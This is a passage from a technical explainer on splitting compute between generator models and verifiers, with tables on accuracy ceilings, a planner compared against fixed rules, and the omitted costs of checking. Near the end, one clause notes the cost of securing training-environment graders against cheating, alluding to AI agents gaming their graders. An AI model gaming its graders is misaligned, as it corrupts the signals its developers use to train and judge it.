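The first factor describes the generator and the second describes the verifier. Only their product affects the ceiling, so halving the false-accept rate raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the generator's odds of being right.

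In the earlier example, with *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, halving *f* raised the ceiling from 79% to about 89%. To get the same result from the generator, a developer would have to raise its accuracy from 30% to 46%, which doubles its odds of being correct.

The next table keeps *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 and shows what halving *f* is worth for other generators.

| Generator's accuracy | Ceiling | Ceiling with *f* halved | Accuracy a better generator would need instead |
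|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 49% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 79% | 89% | 46% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 67% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 94.7% |

Doubling the odds that a generator answers correctly roughly doubles its accuracy if it is nearly always wrong, and roughly halves its error rate if it is nearly always right. A developer can compare the cost of either improvement with the cost of a verifier that accepts half as many wrong answers.

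A better verifier and a better generator are equal only at the ceiling, after enough attempts. A stricter verifier also requires more attempts for each accepted answer, an average of 3.3 in the example with 30% accuracy, compared with 2.1 with the better generator. On a single attempt, the better verifier delivers no additional correct answers, because it can only reject more wrong ones. The generator is therefore the better purchase if both cost the same to build and the system will make few attempts or each attempt is expensive.

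The exchange rate also assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same when the generator improves. They often don't, so a better generator can create a need for a better verifier. If a generator's accuracy rises from 30% to 46% but the verifier accepts its wrong answers twice as often, so that *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ceiling stays at 79%. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17% with the stronger generator. That generator's odds of being correct would have to be about 2.6 times as high just to keep the ceiling where it was.

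### Why fixed rules fail

Iyengar tested a planner called SPLIT against simple rules, such as always using the strongest model or always asking for more judges. SPLIT uses a small set of problems, each with several labelled answers, to estimate how often each generator is right, how often the verifier errs, and how much their failures overlap. It then predicts the success of each combination of generators, samples and checks within the budget, and picks the best.

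The table shows how many percentage points each rule loses compared with the best allocation in hindsight. Each figure is an average over several budgets, and the range runs from the rule's best setting to its worst.

| Rule | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest model | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | 3.4 | 20.7 |
| Divide samples equally among models | 2.3 | 16.7 |
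| Follow the growth rates of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 12.0 |
| Ask for one verdict per answer | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Ask for nine verdicts per answer | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| SPLIT | 0.02 | 0.8 |

The rule "use the strongest model" failed on competition mathematics because one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model took about eight times as much compute as one from the 8-billion-parameter model. When the budget covered only four samples from the small model, the rule produced no answers. The planner drew three samples from the small model, used the rest of the budget for checking, and solved 36% of the problems. The growth rates from Singhi and colleagues failed for the same reason, but Iyengar had adapted them to choose among several models, which they were never meant to do.

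Whether to collect more verdicts depended on how much the judges' mistakes overlapped. They overlapped more in competition mathematics than in graduate-level science. For software agents, the best choice was no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points on average.

A change in a supplier's prices can reverse a decision about verifiers even if every model performs as before. On a set of programming problems, using the strongest model became the best policy when Iyengar charged the same price per token for every model or let the price rise only with the square root of model size. When prices rose more steeply with size, that policy lost 0.9 points.

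The planner can choose well with inaccurate forecasts as long as it ranks the options correctly. On competition mathematics, its largest prediction error across the options averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points because most of the error affected all the options alike. Wrong assumptions could still lead it to choose badly. For the software agents, a version that assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every task lost 2.4 points, nearly as much as the fixed threshold.

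Stopping at the first answer that passed the verifier reduced compute by a further 5% to 25% with about the same success. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points. These figures exclude the resources needed to collect the labelled sample, which a developer has to collect again whenever the generator changes.

### Costs that comparisons leave out

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) reviews how far published results support decisions about spending. Three flaws recur in these results. Some studies count a problem as solved if any candidate answer is correct, although the user receives only one. Others give the system information it would not have in use, such as an answer key. Many leave out part of the cost.

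For a system that will answer *N* queries, the full cost is

cost of building + cost of updates + *N* × average cost per query

Building a verifier includes collecting labels, training it and trying out configurations. Suppose a trained verifier costs $50,000 more to build than a prompted judge and saves one cent per query. The trained verifier pays for itself after 5 million queries. If the developer replaces the generator after 2 million queries and has to train a new verifier for it, the investment loses money.

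Emadi also gives an example in which checking should get nearly half the running budget. A generator is right 20% of the time, and each candidate uses one unit of a 12-unit budget. One selector uses 0.1 units per candidate and, when at least one candidate is correct, picks a correct one 65% of the time. A better selector uses 0.8 units per candidate and does so 95% of the time.

| | Cheap selector | Better selector |
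|---|---|---|
| Candidates affordable | 10 | 6 |
| Total cost | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Chance that a correct candidate exists | 89.3% | 73.8% |
| Chance that the system returns a correct answer | 58.0% | 70.1% |

The better selector gives a better result even with fewer candidates. With the cheap selector, the system could never exceed 65%. The example uses invented numbers and treats a selector's accuracy as the same for any number of candidates. It also leaves out the cost of building the better selector, which could reverse the choice for a system with few users.

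An influential study by Snell and colleagues reported that adapting the method to each question's difficulty could match best-of-N with up to four times less compute. Emadi points out that the researchers estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers per question but did not count the compute used to generate them. That is eight times as many answers as the study's largest search used (256). The researchers also did not itemise the compute used to train their two verifiers and a model for revising answers. In other work that Emadi reviews, the token counts exclude the judge model.

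A cost comparison can hold even when some costs are missing. Suppose system A appears $10,000 cheaper than system B at the same quality. A is still cheaper unless its omitted costs exceed B's by $10,000 or more. A developer can often check this with rough upper and lower limits on the omitted costs.

The studies in this section also leave out some costs, and while some of these omissions favour verifiers, others favour generators. Singhi and colleagues' formula covers only running costs, so it excludes the GPT-4o critiques on which they trained their verifier. Cobbe and colleagues leave out the cost of labelling and training for their verifier, but also the much greater cost of training a generator 30 times larger. That greater cost matters to a company deciding whether to train a large generator, but not to one that has already paid for it or rents it from a supplier.

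### What developers are known to spend

Published figures cover only part of the cost of checking. For human work, they mostly give quantities rather than prices, such as the 800,000 step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. OpenAI's contractors needed 50 minutes per answer to review ChatGPT's code. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take more than 800 hours of an experienced programmer's time.

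The overhead of running verifiers is better documented. It ranges from about 1% for Anthropic's newer safety classifiers to runs that take about ten times as long with the agentic verifier of Sun and colleagues. The overhead differs because a classifier looks for a few kinds of forbidden content in every conversation, while the agentic verifier tries to establish whether one long piece of work meets all its requirements.

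None of these figures shows how a laboratory divides its total spending between generators and verifiers. They also omit the cost of the environments in which agents train and of securing the graders in those environments against cheating.

Even with complete accounts, spending on verifiers would be hard to separate from spending on generators. A set of coding tasks with hidden tests is a verifier, but a developer buys it to train a generator. DeepSeek paid mathematicians to grade proofs, used the grades to train a verifier, and used the verifier to train a generator, so the mathematicians' fees could count as spending on either. The split is clearer at deployment, where a developer can measure the compute that produces an answer separately from the compute that checks it.
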